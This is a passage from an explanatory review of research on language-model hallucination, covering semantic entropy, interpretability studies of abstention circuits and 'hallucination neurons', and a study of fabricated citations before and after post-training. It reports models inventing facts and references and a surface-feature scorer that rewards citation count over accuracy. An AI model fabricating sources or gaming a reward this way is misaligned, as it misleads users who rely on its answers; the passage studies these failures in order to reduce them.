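Chakrabarti also tried to stop one false claim from leading to more. After a false claim, he used a stronger model to adjust the next-word probabilities, suppressing words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This removed 35% to 74% of the later false claims. He calls the result a ceiling, because the method needs the stronger model at every step. That model also stores more facts, so the experiment can't show what a change in decoding would achieve on its own.

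Models that reason before answering should be much less prone to the original form of snowballing, since they don't have to commit to an answer with their first word. But their reasoning is also text, and a false step in it can lead to errors later. Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in a model's thinking are associated with wrong final answers, though their evidence that one causes the other is weak. Chakrabarti ran his models with thinking switched off, so his results do not establish how often current reasoning models snowball.

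### Detecting errors from disagreement

Randomness can also be useful. If a model has no firm answer, asking it several times will produce different ones, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues built on it in *Nature* in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The system samples K answers to the same question. A second model then compares the answers and groups together those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the score is

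H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

A system can withhold its answer when the score is high. If ten samples from the four-answer example split 4, 2, 2 and 2, the score is 1.33, using natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is 0. Three birthday answers with three different dates score 1.10, the maximum for three samples.

The score is 1.33 whether the answer given four times is true or false. The method is therefore useful where greedy decoding always errs, because it flags the question without needing the correct answer. But it also flags the question when the most frequent answer is true, and withholding that answer loses a correct reply.

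Semantic entropy does not detect errors that a model repeats consistently. A model that gives the same false answer ten times scores 0, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that the method treats such an answer as reliable. This is why it missed many of the confident errors on known facts that Simhi and colleagues collected. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting one subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations.

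Snowballing produces consistent errors of this kind because once a mistake is in the text, the model tends to continue from it in the same way each time. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first one in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims.

Raising the temperature to get more varied samples does not reliably make hallucinations easier to detect. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found no consistent improvement, because the extra variation can be unrelated to whether the model is hallucinating. Sampling many answers also takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical method that needs much less, and comparing just two answers can serve as a rough check.

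### When the probabilities are wrong

Judging decoding by a single question with a known answer overstates what it can fix, because the true answer doesn't rank first on every question. Suppose a model always gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and three others 0.2 each. If the model is calibrated, the top answer is true for 40% of the questions and each of the others for 20%. Greedy decoding always picks the top answer, so it is wrong on 60% of the questions. Sampling at temperature 1 is right with a probability of 0.4² + 3 × 0.2², or 28%, so it is wrong on 72%. Random choice therefore adds 12 percentage points of error. The other 60 points come from the probabilities, and no rule that picks an answer from these probabilities alone can remove them.

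If a model assigns a 95% probability to a false answer, greedy decoding is always wrong and sampling at temperature 1 is wrong at least 95% of the time. Methods such as DoLa can do better only by using information other than the final probabilities, and the evidence that they do better in current models is limited.

Lee and colleagues reduced errors more by changing the model's probabilities than by changing how it sampled from them. They continued training the 530-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, put the article's title in front of each sentence so that "he" or "it" had a clear referent, and trained the model only on the second half of each sentence. With the same top-p sampling, the share of details that were wrong fell from 33.3% to 18.3%. Switching to factual-nucleus sampling lowered it further, to 14.5%.

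## What happens inside a model when it answers instead of abstaining

A model can assign a probability of 95% or more to a false answer, so its output probabilities don't always show that it lacks the fact. An earlier stage of its computation might contain a signal that the fact is missing. If so, developers could reduce hallucinations by making better use of that signal, without supplying any new facts.

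### How researchers read and alter activations

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network of simple units called neurons processes the result. Each component adds its output to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations.

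The simplest way to read activations is to train a classifier on them. Researchers record the activations for many right and wrong answers and train the classifier to predict whether each answer is right. If the classifier also works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. But the classifier is not part of the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this information.

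To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its answer changes. A tool called a sparse autoencoder helps them decide what to change. It approximates the list of numbers x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ(x) dⱼ.

Here dⱼ is a pattern, aⱼ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. For any one token, most of the aⱼ are zero. Researchers call the patterns features and label them by looking at the text on which they are active. To strengthen a feature, they add a multiple of it to the activations:

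x_new = x + α dⱼ.

### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then searched for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

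Some of these features respond to names in all four categories. One is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separate known from unknown names are in the middle layers, well before the model produces a word.

The researchers then asked the post-trained version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names, and it abstained on some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it abstained on nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it abstained slightly less often and made up details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

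The added pattern was about twice as large as the activations, so these results show what the feature can do under a strong intervention. When the researchers instead altered the model's weights so that no component could write the unknown-name feature, abstentions fell sharply. This test is a better guide to the feature's ordinary role.

Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, and they suggest that post-training made use of a distinction the model had learned in pretraining. The distinction also seems to matter for recall. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend less to the name when it is unknown. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to known names too.

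A model can recognize a name and still not know the answer to a question about it, so the researchers also looked for features that predict a wrong answer just before the model gives it. In the older Gemma 2B, the best such feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. The feature is also active on news reports that say a cause is under investigation or a detail was not disclosed.

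### An abstention that is on by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. When the researchers gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it wrote "pickleball". When they asked in a chat what sport he played, it replied that it could not find a record of him.

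In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model toward an apology. Features for well-known people and topics suppress this group. Michael Jordan's name activates these suppressing features, so Haiku answers "basketball", but Batkin's name doesn't, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku claimed that Batkin played chess.

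The mechanism can also fail when researchers don't intervene. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had activated several of the same "known" features as Jordan's, though more weakly. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, so Haiku started to answer and produced a well-known title from his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. Haiku declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

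The features that allowed this answer respond to Karpathy's name, but the question was about his papers. Haiku did recognize Karpathy, so the familiarity signal was accurate but didn't indicate that the answer might be wrong. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain more often on invented titles than on obscure real ones. Many of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found would presumably also occur despite such a signal, because those questions concern subjects with Wikipedia articles that the models had largely memorized.

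The account of Haiku is based on a small number of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that each case takes a few hours of human work. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku abstain on the question about Michael Jordan, although a similar change to Gemma made it abstain on a question about a famous player.

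### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans toward answering before it writes anything. They listed 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and treated every other word as the start of an answer. For a question x, they define the margin as

Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x),

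where z_answer is the highest raw score of any answering word and z_abstain the highest score of any abstaining word. A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes its best answering word about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining word (e^3.25). The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

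The researchers tested ten post-trained open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, such as future events. Others come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or with a set of documents that is missing one needed to answer the question.

Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). So, given one question of each kind, the model leaned more toward answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Still, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

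The models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered, so a general bias toward answering can't be the whole problem. Requiring a larger margin before the model answers would reduce hallucinations on unanswerable questions, but the model would abstain even more often on answerable ones.

To locate the source of the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and feedforward layer a dial that can reduce that component's output, even to zero. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two ways, once with pressure to turn all the dials up and once with pressure to turn them down. Components whose dials resisted the pressure made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers call this set the commit-abstain circuit, where "commit" means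 to give an answer.

The researchers divide the circuit into components that promote answering and components that promote abstaining. The answering components tend to come earlier. The push toward answering builds through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model goes on to abstain. It then drops sharply if the model abstains, but keeps growing until about 90% of the way through if the model wrongly answers. The researchers conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the correction comes late and is often too weak.

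Their experiments support this explanation only in part. As expected, amplifying the answering components up to threefold raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 41.8%, and amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold lowered it to 19.7%. But amplifying the abstaining components also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

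However, removing the answering components switched models from abstaining to answering at a rate of 31.7%, and from answering to abstaining at a rate of 3.4%. If the components simply promoted answering, removing them should have made models abstain more often.

The sorting procedure may explain this. It keeps a component's dial turned up if the component raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and a component that pushes toward abstention only on unanswerable questions also meets this condition. Some "answering" components may therefore carry the signal that a question can't be answered. Consistent with this, removing the "answering" components reduced the AUROC by 0.17 on average, while removing the "abstaining" components reduced it by only 0.03. The circuit affects the decision, but the account of an early push and a late correction depends on labels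 that may be wrong for some components.

### What the trained policy improves

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to read the circuit and decide whether the model should abstain. It was right on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 points higher than using the sign of the margin to decide.

Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The average accuracy implies a much smaller change on unanswerable questions. If these made up half the test, as the published rates suggest, the share the policy would let the model answer fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The policy is therefore better at restoring withheld answers than at preventing hallucinations.

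The choice of components matters, since a network given the same number of randomly chosen components was right only about 69% of the time, no better than the margin. But HaMI, an earlier detector that uses whole lists of activations, reached 79%, so most of the improvement did not require locating a circuit. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53 on these questions, perhaps because a model that always abstains is as consistent as one that always gives the same answer.

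Nobody could answer the unanswerable questions in this test from the material supplied. The question about Kalai's birthday is different because it has an answer, which the model lacks. Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their circuit may recognize types of question that call for abstention without detecting gaps in the model's memory.

### Neurons that predict a wrong answer

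In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied questions that do have answers. They asked six open-weight models TriviaQA questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output as the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones, using a penalty that made it ignore nearly all neurons.

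The classifier selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in every model. The table shows how often it was right on new trivia questions and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The table also gives the results of classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Share of neurons selected | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons |
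|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The selected neurons did better than the random ones in every case except on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B, where they did worse than guessing. But these readings come from the answer, so they don't show that a sign of the error was present in the model before it began to write. Questions that a model always gets wrong also tend to concern more obscure subjects than those it always gets right, so some of the neurons may respond to an obscure name rather than to a false answer.

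The researchers next scaled the neurons' activity between zero and three times its normal level. As activity increased, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The effect was uneven and reversed in some models at certain levels. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that guessing an answer is one example of it.

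To find out when the neurons acquired this role, the researchers applied the classifiers to the base versions of the six models. The classifiers still predicted which answers were wrong well above chance, with an AUROC over 0.86 on trivia for the Mistral models. Post-training had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. The difference was large in Mistral-Small but could be slight in the Gemma and Llama models.

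### Whether hallucination has a location

A classifier can find a few predictive neurons even when the signal is spread over thousands. If 50 neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty that Gao and colleagues used tends to keep one or two, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and discard the rest. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had happened by repeating the search with a slightly different method on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The tests used trivia, biomedical questions and questions people had typed into a search engine.

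In Gemma, the selected neurons predicted hallucinations better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on search questions. These figures may partly reflect detection of abstentions, which are probably easy to recognize. The grader counted explicit abstentions as incorrect, so a question on which the model abstained ten times would have been labeled a hallucination.

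The claim about location did not hold up. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. The selection also changed considerably when the researchers resampled the training questions, with two selections sharing on average between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. A classifier with a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons ranked at most a quarter of the original selection near the top. The selections for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared in all three sets.

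A classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. This makes sense if many neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, so different small samples of them work almost equally well.

The selected neurons also had little effect on answers. Switching off nine of them reduced Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop seems specific to the selected ones. In MedGemma, switching off seven neurons reduced accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points. Because these effects are statistically significant, Cavus and colleagues regard them as confirming a causal role. But accuracy fell when the supposed hallucination neurons were off, and because the grader treats abstentions as errors, the test can't show whether the models hallucinated more or abstained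 more.

The researchers tested only two closely related small models and did not check whether the intervention harmed other abilities. Still, their results make it doubtful that a developer could remove hallucination by deleting a few neurons. Gao and colleagues themselves say that simply suppressing such neurons is not enough, because a fix must also keep the model useful.

### Does the model know that it doesn't know?

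Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the activations that produce it must contain information about answerability. This is correct, but it isn't enough to show that the model knows whether a question is answerable. The prompt that produces the activations must contain that information too, and a prompt is only text, which can't know anything. For example, the wording of a question about next century's election results is enough to establish that nobody can answer it.

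A stricter standard is that the signal affects whether the model answers. The familiar-name features meet it, at least in the models tested, because changing them makes a model abstain more or less often. But knowing that one lacks a particular fact takes more than judging whether a name is familiar, as the Karpathy case illustrates. People who know they don't know something can also usually say so when asked. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly.

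Models have fallible cues to their own ignorance, and post-training has connected some of these cues to abstention. A cue with an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.81 is often wrong. Some hallucinations therefore happen because the model doesn't act on the cue, and others because the cue wrongly indicates that the model can answer.

### Pretraining origins and the incentive explanation

Gao and colleagues take the presence of predictive neurons in base models as evidence for Kalai and colleagues' theory of pretraining. This finding is compatible with the theory but hardly tests it, because the theory makes no prediction about neurons. A base model that made errors for some other reason, such as failed recall, could also contain neurons that predict them.

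The finding that the tendency to hallucinate begins in pretraining is compatible with the incentive explanation, which Kalai and colleagues offer only for why hallucinations persist. It would count against the stronger claim that rewards in post-training create the tendency from nothing.

The small changes to the neurons' weights are also ambiguous. Post-training might be unable to alter this part of the model, or developers might never have rewarded abstention strongly enough to change it. To tell which, researchers would have to post-train two copies of the same base model, rewarding abstention in only one, and compare the neurons. None of these studies did so. But Haiku guessed a sport for Batkin when completing text and abstained in a chat, which suggests that post-training can change how a model responds when it is uncertain.

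### Detecting, steering and retraining

The most direct fix is a detector that reads the activations and makes the system abstain when the risk of hallucination is high. Its effect depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the average error rates in Nguyen and colleagues' test apply. Without the detector, a model would answer about 30 of the 100 unanswerable questions and abstain on 288 of the other 900. With it, the model would answer about 25 and abstain on 114. The detector would therefore let the model answer 174 more of the answerable questions, but would prevent only about 5 hallucinations on the unanswerable ones.

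Developers could instead change the activations while the model is running, but the evidence that this works is weaker. Amplifying the abstaining components reduced one kind of error but increased another, and strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma made it abstain on famous people. A third option is to train the model to abstain, so that it learns to use its own cues without a separate detector.

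Tests beyond small models are limited. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where the trained policy gained an average of 6.3 points on two benchmarks held out from training. Gao and colleagues tested detection on a model with 70 billion parameters. The Haiku study examined a commercial model to explain its behavior and did not measure a fix over many questions.

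The margin would also need changes to work on models that think before they answer, because it depends on the first word of the reply, and such a model may recall a true or false fact after that point. A detector would have to read the activations again once the thinking ends. For closed models, only the developer can do this, since outside users can't see the activations.

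## Fabricated citations before and after post-training

Fabricated citations rose steeply with post-training in the open-weight models that Naboulsi tested, even though post-training could teach models to act on any fallible cues they have to their own ignorance. He compared models before and after each stage of post-training and counted the answers that contained a fabricated citation. He registered his predictions and methods before querying any model, so he couldn't choose them to fit the results.

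### Well-known, obscure and nonexistent works

The test has 900 questions, split equally among US federal case law, academic papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions call for a heavily cited work, 100 for a real work with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 for a work that doesn't exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched databases for similar titles and dropped any question that closely resembled a real work.

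Naboulsi included the obscure questions to separate inability from incentive. A model has probably not memorized a paper with ten citations, and it can't have memorized one that doesn't exist. He reasoned that a model should respond to both kinds of question alike if inability were the only cause of fabrication, but differently if training had rewarded it for looking well sourced. He predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions, where he expected the incentive to fabricate to be strongest.

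This reasoning has a gap, because a model can treat the two kinds of question differently only if it can tell them apart, and familiarity might then explain the difference. Fan and colleagues found that models guess more about obscure titles than about invented ones, and they explained this without referring to rewards. Naboulsi's main statistical test also compares obscure questions with well-known ones, so even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. A model that starts citing will get more of the obscure references wrong, so inability alone could produce a steeper rise on those questions.

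The main test covers three families of open-weight models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Tülu 3 families are built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Naboulsi tested each family as a base model, after it was trained to imitate example answers, after preference training, and in its final release. For Tülu 3, the final release follows a round of reinforcement learning.

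Each model answered every question under four prompts: the bare question, and the question with either a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, or a request for a long answer with no mention of sources. This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and counted answers without citations as clean.

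### Do base models only cite less?

On obscure questions alone, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this as a rise across all questions. The table shows the rates across all questions and prompts. Its last column, calculated from Naboulsi's published figures, shows how many of the answers with citations contained a fabricated citation.

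| Model | Stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated, as a share of answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | Imitation | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| | Preference training | 76.1% | 49.4% | 64% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | Imitation | 61.5% | 35.6% | 57% |
| | Preference training | 79.8% | 51.1% | 63% |
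| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | Imitation | 66.6% | 28.5% | 42% |
| | Preference training | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

Base models fabricate fewer citations mostly because they cite less. In Tülu 3 70B, post-training multiplied both the share of answers with a citation and the share with a fabricated one by 4.5. When the base model did cite, it fabricated a reference about as often as the final model. The same is true of OLMo 2. Answers with citations became clearly more likely to include a fabricated one only in Tülu 3 8B. Part of that increase may come from the final model putting more citations in each answer (1.8 instead of 1.2), which gives it more chances to fabricate one.

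This comparison is rough, because the base and final models didn't give citations on the same questions, but it does change what the headline figure means. Base models often repeat the prompt or continue the text in some other way, so a missing citation isn't a sign of caution. Post-training made the models answer, and many of the references they then supplied were false.

The predicted larger rise in fabrication on obscure questions did not appear. From one stage to the next, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor only 1.09 times as large on obscure questions as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). Naboulsi had registered 23 models but run only 12, so the test had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect he had planned for. When he added three more of the registered models, that chance rose to 83% and the ratio fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). Any extra rise on obscure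 questions is therefore probably very small.

In each model family, 60% to 68% of the total rise came at the first stage, when the model imitates example answers, before it receives any rewards. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage changed almost nothing. Rewards can therefore explain at most part of the increase, unless they act indirectly. For instance, if another chatbot wrote the example answers, the model could pick up habits that chatbot had learned from its own rewards.

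### Asking for sources, or for caution

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three original base models, it fell from 9.0% to 0.8% because they mostly stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a long answer raised the rate in post-trained models much less, to about 45%, so length explains only a small part of the effect.

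With fifteen models, the gap shrinks to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models stays the same, but a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also rose, from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi does not know why. Qwen's training text may already have contained many instructions with answers, in which case the label "base" would be a poor guide to its behavior.

Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following alone could explain the effect of asking for citations. His third prompt, which told the models that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, gives some support to that explanation. Averaged over all twelve models, it reduced fabrication from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable questions and from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure ones. On well-known questions, fabrication fell only from 16.2% to 11.4%.

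Missing knowledge can't explain that drop, because the models had the same knowledge under both prompts. They cited when told to cite and withheld citations when told that was better, as instruction-following would predict. A model that had learned to look well sourced above all else should have responded less to the second prompt. But raters probably reward instruction-following too, so instruction-following and incentives are not fully separate explanations.

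The models also seem to contain some information about which of their citations are fabricated. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the activations of Tülu 3 8B as it wrote each citation. On new questions, the classifier separated real from fabricated citations with an AUROC of 0.886. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal seems specific to citations.

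Naboulsi built a scorer to show how a reward could favor fabrication. It rates only an answer's surface features: how many citations it has, whether they follow a standard format, and whether the authors and journals look plausible. He trained it on answers from the Tülu 3 models and tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers. It favored the final model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. Among pairs with the same number of citations, that rate fell to 52%, with nearly all of them tied, so the scorer was rewarding the number of citations.

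This is evidence that a careless grader would favor the models that fabricate more, but no developer used this scorer to train these models. Half of the answers used to train the scorer came from post-trained models. If it learned to favor that half, as the description suggests, the 86% mainly reflects how much more post-trained models in both families cite.

### How reliable the counts are

Naboulsi looked up every citation in scholarly and legal databases and used a language model with web search to judge those the databases did not confirm. He then labeled 150 citations by hand without seeing the verdicts. The automated procedure flagged 78% of the citations he labeled as fabricated, and 78% of the citations it flagged had that label. He was the only labeler, so nobody has checked his judgments.

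The hand check also showed that 8 of 20 citations the databases had confirmed were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore had the judge model re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations, and the figures above include this correction. Without the correction, the gap between post-trained and base models' responses to the request for citations is 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

Partway through the study, the judge model also began to search less, and the share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. The share stayed at 50% even after its searching recovered. Naboulsi found no sign that this change affected some training stages more than others, so it may have inflated the fabrication rates without causing the rise across stages. One test did find an uneven effect on the prompt that invites uncertainty, but it is probably too small to explain the drop from 55% to 14%. The study may undercount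 fabricated court cases because the judge had no case-law database and often stopped after one search.

The direction of the main results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The main tests covered only open-weight models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, working from memory. In an exploratory run on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asking for a long answer raised fabrication more than asking for citations did, so the effect of the prompt may not carry over to closed models.

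### Imitating someone who knows more

The early rise fits an older explanation, in which imitation teaches a model to make things up. In his 2021 essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao considers a model that learns by imitating a person who knows more than it does. Because the person acts on information the model doesn't have, the model must guess that information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it. If the person knows less than the model, it learns to hide what it knows.

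John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reports that he compared a pretrained model to a graph of connected facts and imitation training to learning how to read answers off it. If the training examples include the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has stored that fact, it learns to answer from stored facts. If they include the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the model has never encountered it, the model learns to make up answers, even though the example is correct. Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to hallucinate more because ChatGPT has stored more facts than they have.

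Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that a model trained on an unfamiliar answer may memorize that one answer, which does no harm, or may learn to produce answers of that type whenever someone asks, which leads it to invent them. The people who write the training examples can't avoid this risk because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and loses reward for the invented ones.

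Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that training can change all of a model's parameters, so a model shown the title of the Han Solo film should learn it. The second came from a reader who said that OpenAI's own paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, reports that versions trained only by imitation hallucinated less than both the base models and the versions with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and appeared only in the largest model.

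### Training a model on facts it lacks

A controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) bears on the first objection. Gekhman and colleagues first measured what the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 17 answers per set, and classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. This happened for 36% of the questions. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on new questions.

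The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed this peak accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the worse the model did on held-out questions.

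A simple equation describes most of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the number of known facts that the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for unknown facts. A model that has learned a set made up only of known facts should score 44.2%, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts 28.6%.

In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for Schulman's view that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge.

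The evidence that training on new facts teaches models a habit of guessing is weaker than the evidence that it damages their recall. In the main experiment, the models answered every question, so they could not become more willing to guess. Their recall of stored facts declined, which could also happen if new facts interfere with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which fits interference. The harm also came from training well past the best stopping point, and the researchers tested only one model.

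In a further experiment, the researchers took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, this cut wrong answers from 57% to 22% and right answers from 43% to 36%. With 50 passes of training, it cut wrong answers from 61% to 21% and right ones from 39% to 34%. Unlike abstentions in ordinary text, the "I don't know" examples matched the gaps in the model's knowledge.

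*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), by Kang and colleagues, gives more direct support to the idea of a learned habit. When a model faces an unfamiliar question, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", should therefore change how the model answers when it lacks a fact. The researchers also found that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, hallucinate and can then reward false statements. Controlling how they err made reinforcement learning better at improving the accuracy of long biographies and plot summaries.

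Developers have already acted on such results. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose Llama 3's post-training examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining. They also cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on answers written using retrieved documents made a model less factual, presumably because the documents contained facts the model hadn't learned.

The imitation account explains why most of the rise in fabricated citations came at the first stage, but Naboulsi did not check whether the example answers contained references that the base models could not recall. The models could also have learned from familiar references that an answer should have citations, and then made up the ones they could not recall. A developer could distinguish these possibilities by training two copies of a base model on example answers, with one copy's examples restricted to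 references the base model can already recall.

### How rewards break calibration

Gao expected reinforcement learning to correct the overconfidence that imitation causes, because an overconfident model should earn less reward. But GPT-4 and the five models that Huang and colleagues tested were less well calibrated after post-training. These results differ from Gao's expectation because of what the reward measures.

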